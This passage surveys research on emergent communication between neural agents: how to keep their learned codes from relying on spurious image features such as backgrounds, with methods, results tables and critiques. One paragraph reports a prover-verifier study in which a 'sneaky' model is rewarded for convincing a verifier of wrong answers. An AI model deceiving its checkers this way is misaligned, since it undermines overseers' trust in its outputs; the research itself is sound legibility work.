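| Birds | Separate sets | 88% | 73% | 0.26 |

Again, the agents with the highest accuracy had the least meaningful messages. The single-image game with shapes used only combinations of one shape and one colour, so the scores in the table aren't fully comparable. However, Mu and Goodman also tested all the agents on the same single-image games. The match was 0.04 for agents trained on single images, 0.43 for those trained on shared sets and 0.60 for those trained on separate sets. Agents trained on single images did little better than chance when they had to describe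 sets.

Larger sets generally made similar concepts more likely to get similar messages. Giving the agents different pictures helped for birds even with one target per round, but it did not help for shapes, so the benefit of sets doesn't come only from the different pictures.

The bird results are much weaker than those for shapes, and sets can't remove every spurious feature. Sets cancel details that vary within a category, but they leave in place, and may reinforce, any irrelevant feature that most members of the category share. For example, if most photographs of a seabird show water, a larger set will make water a clearer cue.

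Agents trained on separate sets also usually used the same string for red triangles, which Mu and Goodman transcribed as "deeee". To test whether the agents combined meanings systematically, the researchers trained a model to turn the messages for two concepts, such as "green" and "triangle", into a message for the combination. For new combinations, receivers were right 70% of the time with the model's messages, 84% with the sender's own, and 56% with the sender's message for the most similar concept. The code clearly had some regular structure, but it was hard to follow. The message for "yellow triangle" combined symbols from both parts, while the one for "green triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle".

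### Training with many partners

Designers can also vary an agent's partners instead of the pictures. An agent that talks to many others should find it harder to rely on one partner's peculiarities. In practice, larger populations of agents have often failed to produce more structured codes, although larger groups of people do. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) attributes this failure to earlier experiments using agents that learned in ways that were too similar. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with improvements mostly in populations whose agents differ or imitate each other.

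Imitation can produce a shared code without central control. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations in which every agent could both send and receive. After each round, the receiver learned to identify the target from the sender's symbol and to send that symbol in the same situation. The researchers measured how often two agents would choose the same symbol for the same scene, and found that codes with more agreement were easier to learn.

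A population of agents could agree perfectly on a code that describes only brightness, and a newcomer might learn it quickly because brightness is easy to detect. Mahaut and colleagues found that vision networks from outside a community easily learned its protocol, even though the community's members differed in design and training. But one component of the messages the researchers examined seemed to stand for dark things on white backgrounds. Diverse partners discourage the use of a feature only if some of them cannot detect it.

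### Drawings that strangers understand

Strangers have to learn a private convention before they can use it, but drawings may avoid this problem because a line looks much the same to every agent. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, trained separate groups of agents to communicate through sketches of 20 straight lines. The sender and receiver saw different images of the same class, and the receiver chose from ten candidates. Each group trained until its members understood each other in 95% of rounds with handwritten digits or 60% with CIFAR-10 photographs. Kim then paired senders and receivers from different groups that had never interacted:

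| Data | Agents per group | Success within group | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 95% | 22.9% |
| Digits | 256 | 95% | 89.8% |
| Photographs | 1 | 60% | 15.7% |
| Photographs | 64 | 60% | 46.0% |

Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. An agent in a group of one trained with itself. Agents' success with partners they had not trained with rose much more slowly when one receiver trained with many senders, or one sender with many receivers, than when there were many of both.

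The total amount of training grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, although the number of possible pairs grew with the square of that number. Kim takes this as evidence that the agents did not learn a separate code for each partner. Larger groups also produced sketches closer to reference sketches that a program had optimised to resemble the original images. Agents whose sketches were closer to these references tended to communicate better with strangers.

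### Whether people can read the result

The drawings remained "highly abstract to the human eye", even in the largest groups. Agents that had never interacted understood each other's sketches, but they had the same network design and had trained in the same way on the same kind of images, so they could have learned to recognise the same subtle patterns, which a person might not notice. Their success shows that a code is no longer private to one group, but it doesn't show that people would understand it, because people differ from the agents much more than the agents differ from each other.

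An earlier sketching experiment supports the same conclusion. *Learning to Draw* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) found that agents trained only to win the game communicated successfully through drawings that people could not decipher, even though the agents used vision networks pretrained on photographs. The drawings became easier for people to interpret when training added a reward, separate from winning, for resembling the original photograph, as measured with a pretrained network. Agents still succeeded almost as often, and one trained this way could play with a human receiver.

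### Choosing what to vary

All these methods depend on a designer's judgement about what messages should leave out. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues treated position as irrelevant, but a robot that has to fetch an object needs to know where it is. Random recolouring discourages messages about colour, which would be a mistake if the agents had to sort ripe fruit from unripe. When the game uses sets of images, someone has to decide which images belong together, so the choice of examples brings human categories into the game.

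A designer may also overlook a feature. Suppose every photograph of a cow in a collection shows grass. Cropped and recoloured copies will still usually show grass, larger sets will contain more of it, and every partner can see it. To make "grass" fail as a name for cows, the designer has to suspect that the agents are using it and then find or create pictures of cows without grass.

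## Adding an adversary that forges the sender's image

Designers can vary only the irrelevant features they think of, and they may overlook one such as grass. Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024), in *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, tried a remedy that doesn't need a list of these features. They added a third neural network, an adversary, which reads the sender's message and generates a fake image to fool the receiver. If the message conveys only that the background is dark, a fake with a dark background fits it as well as the real target does, so the receiver has to rely on something other than the background.

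### Cubes and spheres on grey backgrounds

The images come from a dataset that Bernard and Mickus (2023) built for an earlier version of the game, described in *So many design choices*. Each computer-drawn image shows one object on a grey background. The object is a cube or a sphere, large or small, red or blue, at the top or bottom, and on the left or right. These five binary features give 32 categories, with 1,000 images in each. Images in the same category differ in background shade, lighting, and the object's orientation, exact colour and exact position. Bernard and colleagues wanted messages to describe the category and not these details.

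The sender sees one image and sends up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 16, and the receiver chooses between a target and one distractor. Bernard and colleagues varied how much the choice of images reveals about the categories:

| Environment | Target | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct signal | another image from the same category as the sender's | from a different category |
| Indirect signal | the sender's own image | from a different category |
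| No signal | the sender's own image | from any category |

A message about the background can identify the target in the indirect and no-signal environments, but not in the direct one.

### Two scores

Abstractness measures how far messages leave out the details of a single image. The sender describes an image, and the receiver then has to choose between that original and another image from the same category. If p is the probability that the receiver assigns to the other image, then

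abstractness = 2 · p(other image | original, other image, message)

The score is near 0 if the message singles out the original and 1 if the receiver can't tell which of the two the sender saw.

Category communication efficiency measures whether the message leads the receiver to the right category when the original is not available. The candidates are another image from the original's category and a distractor from a different one:

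efficiency = p(same-category image | same-category image, distractor, message)

A receiver that ignored all messages would have the maximum abstractness of 1, but an efficiency of only 0.5 because it would be guessing. High efficiency isn't enough either. Images from the same category tend to look alike, so a message full of image-specific details may still point to the right candidate. Bernard and colleagues conclude that agents communicate about categories only if both scores are high.

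### Agents that drift towards categories

They trained 40 pairs of agents in each environment, after first training the agents' vision networks to compress and rebuild images. They also trained decision trees to predict each of the five features from the number of times each symbol appeared in a message, where guessing would be right half the time. The median results were:

| Environment | Efficiency | Abstractness | Shape predicted | Other four features, average |
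|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct signal | 0.986 | 0.992 | 64% | 99.8% |
| Indirect signal | 0.992 | 0.853 | 82% | 99.6% |
| No signal | 0.771 | 0.511 | 62% | 78% |

In the indirect environment, the messages contained little that was specific to one image. Their abstractness was 0.853, which means that the receiver gave the original image a probability of 57% and another image from its category 43%. The messages also conveyed shape better than those in the direct environment did. Bernard and colleagues had instead expected the agents to describe low-level features such as the background, since both agents saw the same image.

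The agents quickly learned to identify individual images, but abstractness and category efficiency rose only gradually over 1,000 epochs of 1,000 updates each. The task did not require this shift, because messages about the background could also identify the target. In the talk *Studying the syntax and semantics of emergent languages*, Bernard (2023) reported that the shift does not depend on pretraining the vision networks, although pretraining helps. He suggested that always taking the distractor from another category may be enough for agents to discover the categories.

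The reward may also slightly favour category features. Two images can have almost the same background shade, but in this environment the candidates always differ in at least one of the five features. A code that conveyed all five would never fail, so agents that already win most rounds with image details could still improve by adding category features.

In the game without any signal, a perfect category code would still win about 98% of rounds if distractors come evenly from the 22 training categories, because only one in 22 would share the target's category. Yet efficiency and abstractness were both far lower. Bernard and colleagues trained these agents for only 200 epochs, but preliminary runs suggested that more training would have made little difference.

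### How the forgery works

Bernard and colleagues added the adversary to the environment without a signal, since photographs rarely come with suitable category labels. One round works as follows:

1. The sender sees an image and sends a message.
2. The adversary reads the same message, adds some random noise to its internal representation of it, and draws a fake image.
3. The receiver gets the message with three candidates (the target, the distractor and the fake) and assigns a probability to each.
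4. The training procedure updates the three networks separately, each with its own loss.

The receiver's loss is

−log p(target | target, distractor, fake, message)

Suppose the message conveys only that the target's background is dark. If the distractor has a light background and the adversary has drawn a dark one, the receiver can rule out the distractor but has to split its probability evenly between the target and the fake, so its loss is log 2. If the message also conveys that the object is a cube and the adversary has drawn a shapeless blob, the receiver can reject the fake too and bring the loss close to 0.

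The adversary's loss is

−log p(fake | distractor, fake, message)

The adversary's loss falls when the receiver scores the fake image as a better match for the message than the distractor. The adversary therefore has to learn to interpret the sender's messages and generate the images they describe.

The sender's reward is +1 if the receiver prefers the target to the distractor and −1 otherwise. It doesn't depend on the fake, so the adversary can only affect the sender through the receiver. In the sequence Bernard describes in his talk, the sender communicates a low-level feature, the adversary learns to copy it, the receiver starts to rely on other features, and the sender then does better by communicating about those.

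This only works if no network gets too far ahead of the others. Bernard and colleagues keep a running average, ŝ, of each network's performance. For the sender, ŝ is the probability that the receiver gives the target over the distractor. For the receiver, it is the probability of the target among all three candidates, and for the adversary, the probability of the fake over the target. They convert these averages into scores,

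w(sender) = 2ŝ − 1, w(receiver) = 3ŝ − 1, w(adversary) = 2ŝ

and multiply each network's loss by its share of exp(−w/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights differ. For example, if the averages are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and τ is 1, the sender's loss gets 30% of the weight, the receiver's 16% and the adversary's 54%. Training concentrates on the network that is doing worst, which here is the adversary.

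Networks that generate images leave visible flaws, so the receiver could learn to reject any flawed image without considering the message. Bernard and colleagues therefore pass the real candidates through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder has the same kind of image decoder as the adversary, so the real candidates acquire similar flaws.

### A small gain in abstractness

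The comparison below is for the environment without a signal, again with 40 runs in each condition:

| Measure | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractness | 0.511 | 0.594 |
| Category efficiency | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| Shape predicted | 62.4% | 60.9% |
| Size predicted | 86.9% | 90.1% |
| Colour predicted | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| Horizontal position predicted | 81.2% | 86.7% |
| Vertical position predicted | 75.4% | 83.8% |

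The rise in abstractness is probably not due to chance (p ≈ 0.02), but it closes only about a sixth of the gap to a perfect score. When the receiver had to choose between the original and another image from its category, it gave the other image a probability of 30%, up from 26%. Category efficiency did not change significantly (p ≈ 0.5). The messages therefore contained less information about individual images but were no better at identifying categories.

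Bernard and colleagues also looked at the forgeries. Many had severe defects, but most reproduced the background correctly. They take this as evidence that the sender had been describing the background and that the adversary stopped the receiver from relying on that alone.

The autoencoder may account for some of the gain. It changes the receiver's copy of the target but not the sender's, so, like altered views, it makes fine pixel details less useful. Bernard and colleagues report no run with the autoencoder but without the adversary, which would have separated its effect from the adversary's. In preliminary experiments, they tried adding random noise to the images, but it only made training less reliable.

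The adversary mattered even less where the agents already had an indirect signal. Bernard reports a final abstractness of 0.876 with the adversary and 0.853 without it, and writes that the adversary "does not seem to make a big difference". It raised abstractness early in training, but the agents without an adversary later caught up.

### Easy to draw is not the same as irrelevant

The adversary has no information about which features the designers want. It discourages messages about whatever it can draw convincingly, which may include the object's colour, since a patch of red or blue is presumably easy to draw. Colour is one of the five category features, but the decision trees predicted it less well with the adversary than without it, and at 60% they were not far above guessing.

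This explanation is incomplete, because a large patch in the top left corner should also be easy to draw, yet messages conveyed size and position better. Bernard and colleagues do not explain the difference or report significance tests for individual features. The decision trees also ignore the order of symbols, so they could miss colour information that depends on it. The average accuracy over all five features rose only from 75% to 76%, so the agents mostly replaced some category features with others.

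Texture would cause the opposite problem. Image decoders of this kind tend to produce blurry pictures, so an unwanted code based on fine texture could survive the adversary. In this experiment, the autoencoder would probably have blurred the real candidates too, but then it, not the adversary, would be removing the texture.

Bernard and colleagues hope that better training of the adversary will strengthen its effect. That may be true up to a point, but a perfect forger would be useless. It could draw a realistic large red cube as easily as a dark background, so the receiver would split its probability between target and fake whatever the message described. Its loss would be log 2 for both a category code and a background code. The method needs an adversary that draws the unwanted features well and the wanted ones badly, but its training does not ensure this.

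Much better forgers are now available. *EmCom-Diffusion* (Omoto and Taniguchi, 2026) adapts Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, to draw photographs from agents' messages. It uses the generator to measure what the messages contain and does not train agents against it. By one measure of visual similarity, the generated images scored 0.247 against the originals, compared with 0.022 for images drawn from random symbols and 0.438 for those drawn from human captions. However, the method can't yet be used to determine whether the messages preserve the identity of objects, their layout or their texture, so it would not show on its own whether an adversary had removed the right things.

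There appears to be no published replication of the adversary experiment, and no test of it on photographs. The evidence comes from one dataset of simple objects, and the dataset's designers knew every feature in advance.

### Adversaries with a defined target

In 2023, Bernard and Mickus had used a different kind of adversarial training, choosing distractors more often from categories that the agents currently confused with the target's. With pretrained vision networks, this raised the average probability of the target from 0.959 to 0.983. However, the method requires category labels, which the forger was meant to make unnecessary.

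Other adversarial schemes use an external standard to define a bad message. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model, the prover, to write solutions that a verifier could check. In some rounds the prover was "sneaky" and earned reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. As the verifier became harder to fool, honest solutions had to become easier to check. The sneaky prover resembles the forger, but the known answer to each problem determines which solutions the verifier should reject.

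This improvement reduced accuracy. The prover solved about 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after. Their version of the older method reached 22.3%. The rewritten solutions were generally shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

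An adversary can also target particular content. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that pass each other internal states instead of text. A decoder learns to reconstruct one agent's private input from that agent's messages, and the agent learns to alter its messages so that the decoder fails but the other agents can still do the task. With four agents on a privacy benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 87% to 22%, while the task score fell from 0.72 to 0.71. A stronger decoder might recover more of the private input.

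The same approach could remove information about the background from messages about cubes and spheres. Designers would train a decoder to predict the background shade from the message and penalise the sender when the decoder succeeded. The penalty would not target the object's colour, but the designers would first have to identify the background as a problem. They would also need data in which the background is unrelated to the categories. Otherwise, as with the light circles and dark squares earlier, the decoder could predict the background from a message that named only the shape, and the designers would penalise the code they wanted.

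## Penalties and bottlenecks added to the training loss

A decoder that penalises messages about the background is useful only to designers who already suspect that the agents will communicate about it. Other researchers add loss terms or channel limits that favour a general property of a good code. In 2024, Kouwenhoven and colleagues targeted the drift that Bouchacourt and Baroni had measured, in which agents come to represent images similarly to each other but their representations no longer reflect the similarities between the images.

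### Keeping both agents close to the image

Their agents received photographs as features from DinoV2, a vision network trained on unlabeled images and kept frozen during the game. Each agent passed these features through its own trainable linear layer, which is where drift could occur. The researchers used 1,200 photographs of everyday scenes from MS COCO and drew distractors from the target's category. Messages had two symbols from a vocabulary of 40, the best of 42 settings. The researchers ran each condition with 15 random seeds.

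With the ordinary task loss, the agents' representations again became more like each other and less like the input. The same happened at every channel size, and with features from two other vision networks. Kouwenhoven and colleagues then added this penalty to the task loss:

(1 − RSA(sender, receiver)) + (1 − RSA(sender, image)) + (1 − RSA(receiver, image))

RSA compares rankings of similarity, which change in jumps, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of sorting to obtain gradients.

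The sender–receiver term would not be enough alone, because agents can agree perfectly on similarities that have nothing to do with the picture. In the earlier example with two dogs and a car, the agents scored 1 with each other and −1 with the input, so the sender–receiver term would be 0, its lowest possible value, while each image term would be 2. Low image terms, by contrast, nearly guarantee that the agents agree. If both agents score 0.9 with the input, their score with each other cannot be lower than 0.62.

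| | Task loss only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' agreement with each other | rises in training | rises in training |
| Agents' agreement with the image | falls | rises |
| Success on new COCO pairs | high | about the same |
| Success on Winoground pairs | lower | no better |
| Success on pure noise | above chance | still above chance |
| Agents' agreement about noise | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| TopSim | lower | higher |

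The penalty therefore prevented the drift without hurting task performance, but it did not make the messages more useful. Winoground contains 400 pairs of photographs whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree. Messages that identify the objects but not their relation can't distinguish the two photographs. Agents did about as well on these pairs as on noise, with or without the penalty. This is a demanding test because COCO isn't designed to teach such distinctions.

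Kouwenhoven and colleagues treat success on noise as a sign that messages convey spurious features. By that standard, the penalty did not remove these features. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is partly because the agents agree more closely about noise. That explanation seems plausible, since two layers that both stay close to DinoV2's features should also process a random vector similarly.

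The penalty might fail to improve the messages because it applies to the agents' internal representations of images, and the researchers found that it had virtually no effect on the task loss. A sender can preserve all of DinoV2's similarities internally and still choose its two symbols according to whichever property wins the game.

The method also requires access to the internals of both agents during training, which designers may not have if different organisations build the agents. The penalty encourages the agents to treat the same things as similar that the pretrained encoder does, even if the encoder places cows on grass close to sheep on grass. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know which concepts DinoV2's features contain.

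### TopSim and agreement between agents

Without the penalty, TopSim rose with the agents' agreement (correlation 0.84). Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this is a by-product of the game. The receiver has to match its view of the images to the sender's using only the messages, which is easier when the messages have a consistent structure. TopSim would then be an indirect measure of how closely the agents agree, and a rise in TopSim after a change to the game may only mean that the change made the agents more alike.

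The correlation between agreement and TopSim doesn't establish which one causes the other. It fell to 0.41 with the penalty, but agreement then hardly varied between runs (standard deviation 0.003), so there was little variation in agreement to explain TopSim.

Researchers still use TopSim as evidence of what messages are about. Vanderplaetse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a high value means the language "is based on the attributes of the image". Whether it does depends on how researchers measure distances between images. A high TopSim connects messages to listed attributes if the distances count differences in those attributes, but if the distances come from a vision network's features, it connects messages only to similarity in those features. A penalty that ties the sender to the same features may then raise TopSim partly because the penalty and the metric share them.

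### Rebuilding the observation from the message

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, apply a loss to the messages themselves. Each agent converts what it sees, o, into a list of 128 features, φ(o). An autoencoder compresses these features into discrete symbols and then tries to recover them. If φ̂(o) is the recovered version, the loss is

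‖φ(o) − φ̂(o)‖²

The task reward trains the agent to act on the messages it receives, but not to choose the symbols it broadcasts.

Lin and colleagues tested this in three games. In one, two agents each saw a small photograph and exchanged messages to name the classes. In another, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents searched a grid for a goal and were scored on the number of steps they took.

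| Training of messages | Photographs, reward | Doors, reward | Goal, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Task reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Task reward with signalling and listening terms | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

When they trained the sender on the task reward as well as the autoencoder loss, results got worse in the first two games and stayed about the same in the third. They suspect the reward is too loosely related to what the sender sees, so it adds noise to the training signal.

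The evidence that people can interpret these messages is informal. Lin and colleagues grouped about 4,000 messages from the door game by similarity and looked at the matching scenes. One group corresponded to an open red door and another to moments when neither agent could see a door. But these scenes contain little except doors and walls, so the agents had few spurious features to report.

The agents indiscriminately broadcast what they see, and Lin and colleagues expect the method to fail where agents need to be selective. Each agent also learns its own autoencoder, so two agents may use different symbols for the same thing.

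*Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) uses a related loss for test-time adaptation. An agent first plays a discrimination game with itself. It encodes its own message, and the loss falls as the result becomes more similar to the target than to the distractors. Because the agent doesn't have to recover the whole target, it can again leave out information that isn't needed to tell the target from the distractors.

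### Limiting how much a message conveys

Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, combine the task reward with a reconstruction term and a price on information. In simplified form, their agents maximise

λ_U · E[U] − λ_I · E[‖x − x̂‖²] − λ_C · I(x; m)

U is the task reward, and x̂ is a decoder's reconstruction of the input x from the message m. I(x; m) is the mutual information between inputs and messages, roughly the number of bits the code uses. The three weights balance these terms. A large λ_C leads to silence, and a large λ_I leads to full descriptions that may be too detailed for people.

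They tested this with a game in which the receiver had to tell a target colour from a distractor. They compared the agents' codes with the World Color Survey, which records how speakers of 110 languages name 330 colour chips. On a measure of dissimilarity, the languages were on average 0.16 from the nearest code the agents produced, compared with 0.42 for agents trained on the task alone.

Unlike TopSim, this comparison is direct evidence about meaning, but two details of the experiment helped the agents. First, the researchers changed λ_C gradually, so the agents passed through many codes, from coarse to fine, and each language needed to resemble only one of them. Agents trained on the task alone produced a much narrower range of codes. Second, the agents received colours as coordinates in a space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people, so the reconstruction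 term gave larger penalties to confusions that people would notice more. Distances between pixel values are not guaranteed to match perceived differences in this way.

Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, applied the same kind of objective to photographs. The sender and receiver saw two objects from one photograph, such as two baseball players, and the receiver had to pick the target. About 36 English speakers had named each target object. Gualdoni and colleagues trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights and measured how far each code departed from English names, on a scale from 0 to 1:

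| Training | Departure from English | Difference in vocabulary size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.84 | 559 | 95% |
| Reconstruction only | 0.60 | 1,687 | 83% |
| Compression only | 0.99 | 381 | 58% |
| Best mixture | 0.55 | 22 | 72% |

The best mixture gave 98% of the weight to reconstruction, 1.5% to compression and 0.5% to the task. Agents trained only on the task were the most successful, but their communication was far from English. Most of the gain in alignment came from reconstruction, which scored 0.60 on its own, compared with 0.55 for the mixture (lower is better). The compression term had a much larger effect on vocabulary size than on alignment.

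The agents never saw the English names, but the researchers used those names to identify the best weights. A designer without them would not know which of the 270 pairs to choose. The vision network that supplied the features had also learned from labelled photographs, although Gualdoni and colleagues argue that its influence was negligible. Even the best agents used extra words for what the researchers call "spurious distinctions", especially among unusual members of a category. For typical objects, the departure from English fell to 0.45.

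A related workshop paper, *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* (2022), reports that a larger weight on reconstruction helped agents handle harder tasks and new inputs. It also tested translation between English and the agents' code by pairing simulated English speakers with trained receivers. More complex codes improved the pairs' performance, but only until the codes were as complex as English.

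### What a one-bit channel keeps

A sender limited to a few bits keeps whatever is most useful for the game. That may be the background, so a limit on information won't necessarily remove irrelevant details.

Suppose each image shows a circle or a square on a light or dark background, with all four combinations equally common. The program that picks distractors happens to choose an image whose background differs from the target's in 80% of rounds and whose shape differs in 50%, independently. The receiver wins whenever the message distinguishes the target from the distractor, and guesses otherwise.

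| What the message conveys | Bits | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Background and shape | 2 | 95% |
| Background | 1 | 90% |
| Shape | 1 | 75% |

The sender does best to convey both the background and the shape when it has two bits, and only the background when it has one. A penalty on information has the same effect if it exceeds five percentage points of success per bit, because adding the shape to the background takes one more bit and raises success by only five points. The background code and the shape code use the same number of bits, so the penalty alone gives the sender no reason to choose one over the other.

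The result reverses if distractors differ from the target in shape more often than in background. The choice of distractors therefore determines which feature survives compression. A reconstruction term adds a separate bias, probably also towards the background, as in the earlier example with light and dark backgrounds.

Agents may compress to some extent even without a penalty. Kharitonov and colleagues found that messages carried little more information than the task required. In a brief check across many trained codes, *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* found that codes with more varied messages tended to be more successful (correlation 0.57). It did not find strict minimisation and left the question open.

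### Receivers that fit one sender too closely

The receiver offers another place to intervene. For a reconstruction game, the two parts into which Rita and colleagues split the loss in *Emergent Communication* are

H(X | M) + E[KL(R*(· | m) ‖ R(· | m))]

The first part measures how ambiguous the messages are. In the second part, R is the actual receiver, and R* is the best possible receiver for the current sender.

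The agents trained on 4,000 of a million possible objects, which had six attributes with ten possible values each. The first part of the loss soon fell to nearly zero for both training objects and new ones, so the messages were unambiguous. The second part kept falling for training objects but rose for new ones. The receiver was memorising the sender's messages instead of learning a rule that extended to new objects, and the sender then adapted to that receiver.

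Rita and colleagues tried replacing the receiver after every sender update. They trained each new receiver only until its performance on held-out objects stopped improving. To score the resulting code, they trained another receiver and measured how many attributes of new objects it recovered.

| Receiver | Score on new objects | TopSim |
|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Standard methods against overfitting, best combination | 0.87 | 0.30 |
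| Replaced and stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 |

Replacing the receiver takes a lot of resources, so the middle row is useful in practice. The sender still needs a loss term that puts some pressure on it to suit its receiver. Removing that term lowered the score on new objects by about 15 points.

They found smaller gains with photographs, mainly when training data were scarce. With a hundredth of the ImageNet training set, success on new images rose from 51% to 64%. TopSim did not rise along with success, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the two strongly correlated in their own image game. The gains also don't show that messages name objects, since a code based on pixels can also work on new photographs.

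### Noise in the channel

Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, corrupted the messages instead, replacing each symbol, with probability ε, by a different symbol chosen at random. The loss depends on how many features the receiver gets wrong. They proved that, under certain assumptions and if the noise is not too strong, the best one-to-one codes are exactly those with a separate symbol for each feature.

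The earlier two-symbol codes for red and blue circles and squares show why. The structured code used one symbol for colour and one for shape, and the swapped code exchanged the messages for the blue circle and the blue square. With ε = 0.1, the receiver gets an average of 0.20 features wrong with the structured code and 0.28 with the swapped one. The swapped code does worse because an error in its first symbol alone changes both features, whereas any single error in the structured code changes only one.

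The experiments used computer-drawn objects with four colours and four shapes, and 100 seeds for each noise level. Average TopSim rose from 0.79 without noise to 0.87 at ε = 0.1, then declined, while accuracy fell as noise increased. When the researchers left some combinations of colour and shape out of training, the agents' messages for those combinations did not follow the pattern of their other messages, though some further training on all combinations soon improved this.

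Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, allowed messages of varying length and tested two other kinds of noise. Erasure replaces a symbol with a blank, and deletion removes it, which shortens the message. Redundancy per symbol mostly stayed the same or fell, although the researchers had expected agents to add redundancy to protect their messages. Moderate erasure raised TopSim when agents received lists of attributes, but the pattern was much less clear for images. Deletion raised TopSim for images but barely changed it for attribute lists. Success fell as noise increased in nearly every setting.

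### Structure around arbitrary labels

Noise gives messages structure, but the loss determines which features that structure follows. In Kuciński and colleagues' experiments, the receiver had to name colour and shape separately, so the training signal included features the designers had chosen. Klamra and colleagues also trained their receivers partly on listed attributes.

Kuciński and colleagues tested how much this mattered by scrambling the labels. They randomly shuffled the 16 combinations of colour and shape and gave each one two new labels based on its new place. One label might then cover red cubes, blue spheres and two other unrelated combinations. The agents developed codes that had a separate symbol for each new label and were no longer structured by colour and shape. TopSim was high when measured against the new labels.

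They also give a general argument that data alone can't settle the matter. If all combinations of features are equally common, shuffling them leaves the data distribution unchanged. Nothing in the data then distinguishes colour and shape from a scrambled pair of features, so a preference for colour and shape has to come from the loss, the network or another design choice.

A high TopSim or good performance on new combinations is therefore evidence that a code has regular parts, but not that people would recognise what those parts mean. The comparisons with colour terms and English names come closer to testing whether people would, but their results also don't depend on which symbol stands for which meaning, so a person would still need to be told what each symbol means.

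## Teaching agents human concepts and words

Designers can have agents use concepts or words that people already know, so that people don't have to learn an unfamiliar code. Concept supervision does this by tying messages, or units inside an agent, to labels, concepts or words that people choose. The methods range from loose ones, in which agents invent a small set of symbols meant to be easy for people to learn, to strict ones, in which agents learn to write and read descriptions in a vocabulary that the designers wrote.

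### Symbols that people can learn

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) trained agents without human labels. They limited each message to one of a small set of prototypes, which are vectors the agents learn during training. The distance between prototypes can vary, so similar symbols can have similar meanings. Ordinary one-hot symbols (lists of zeros with a single 1) don't allow this because they are all equally far apart.

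In one of their games, a lost child on a 9 × 9 grid signals its location to a parent with a limited field of view. The trained agents used only nine prototypes, each for a different patch of the grid. The distance between two prototypes accounted for about half the variation in the distance between the places they referred to.

Karten and colleagues then tested whether people could learn this code. Each of 76 participants played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with a trained agent as partner. They saw the symbols as on-screen buttons, arranged by the distances between prototypes, and had to work out the meanings from experience. A second group used one-hot symbols, randomly assigned to the same arrangement of buttons. Teams using prototypes needed 12.74 steps on average to reunite parent and child, compared with 13.64 for the one-hot group. The advantage was clear when the person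 was the sender (13.09 against 14.54 steps) but not when the person was the receiver.

The gain is small, and it probably comes from the layout of the buttons, which resembled the map. Location was almost the only thing worth communicating in this game. If the agents had learned from photographs, neighbouring prototypes might have stood for similar levels of brightness, and the layout would have helped people learn a code for brightness.

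The prototypes were also harder to interpret in a more complex game, in which cars that could not see each other had to cross a junction. One prototype often covered several places, and agents sent the same prototype whether they were about to drive on or brake. People who played this game never had to read the code, because a program translated the messages into warning signs on a map.

### Learning one concept at a time

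Designers can teach agents human concepts without naming them, by choosing which examples to group together. Composition through Decomposition, a method from Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, does this in two stages. In the first, all the targets in a round share exactly one concept. The sender might see a blue circle and a blue square, and must describe them with one word from a codebook, a list of learned vectors. In the second, the targets share several concepts, and the sender combines several words from the same codebook.

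The sender averages its vectors for the targets into a single vector z, and the nearest codebook vector w becomes the word. Besides the task loss, training minimises

‖sg(z) − w‖² + β‖z − sg(w)‖²

where sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first part moves the word towards the sender's vector, and the second moves the sender's vector towards the word.

Carmeli and colleagues tested the agents on combinations of concepts that had not appeared in training. They measured success at finding the targets, and also how well words and concepts matched one to one, using the dictionary score they had introduced in 2024:

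| Data | Second stage only: success, match | First stage only: success, match | Both stages: success, match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lists | 25%, 0.25 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes | 26%, 0.47 | 81%, 1.00 | 99%, 1.00 |
| Pairs of digits | 41%, 0.58 | 89%, 0.96 | 81%, 0.95 |
| QR codes | 98%, 0.17 | 48%, 0.52 | 95%, 0.17 |

On the first three datasets, agents that had only described single concepts could immediately combine them. Having several targets was essential for matching words to concepts. When Carmeli and colleagues cut the number of first-stage targets from two to one, the match became almost random, though success hardly changed.

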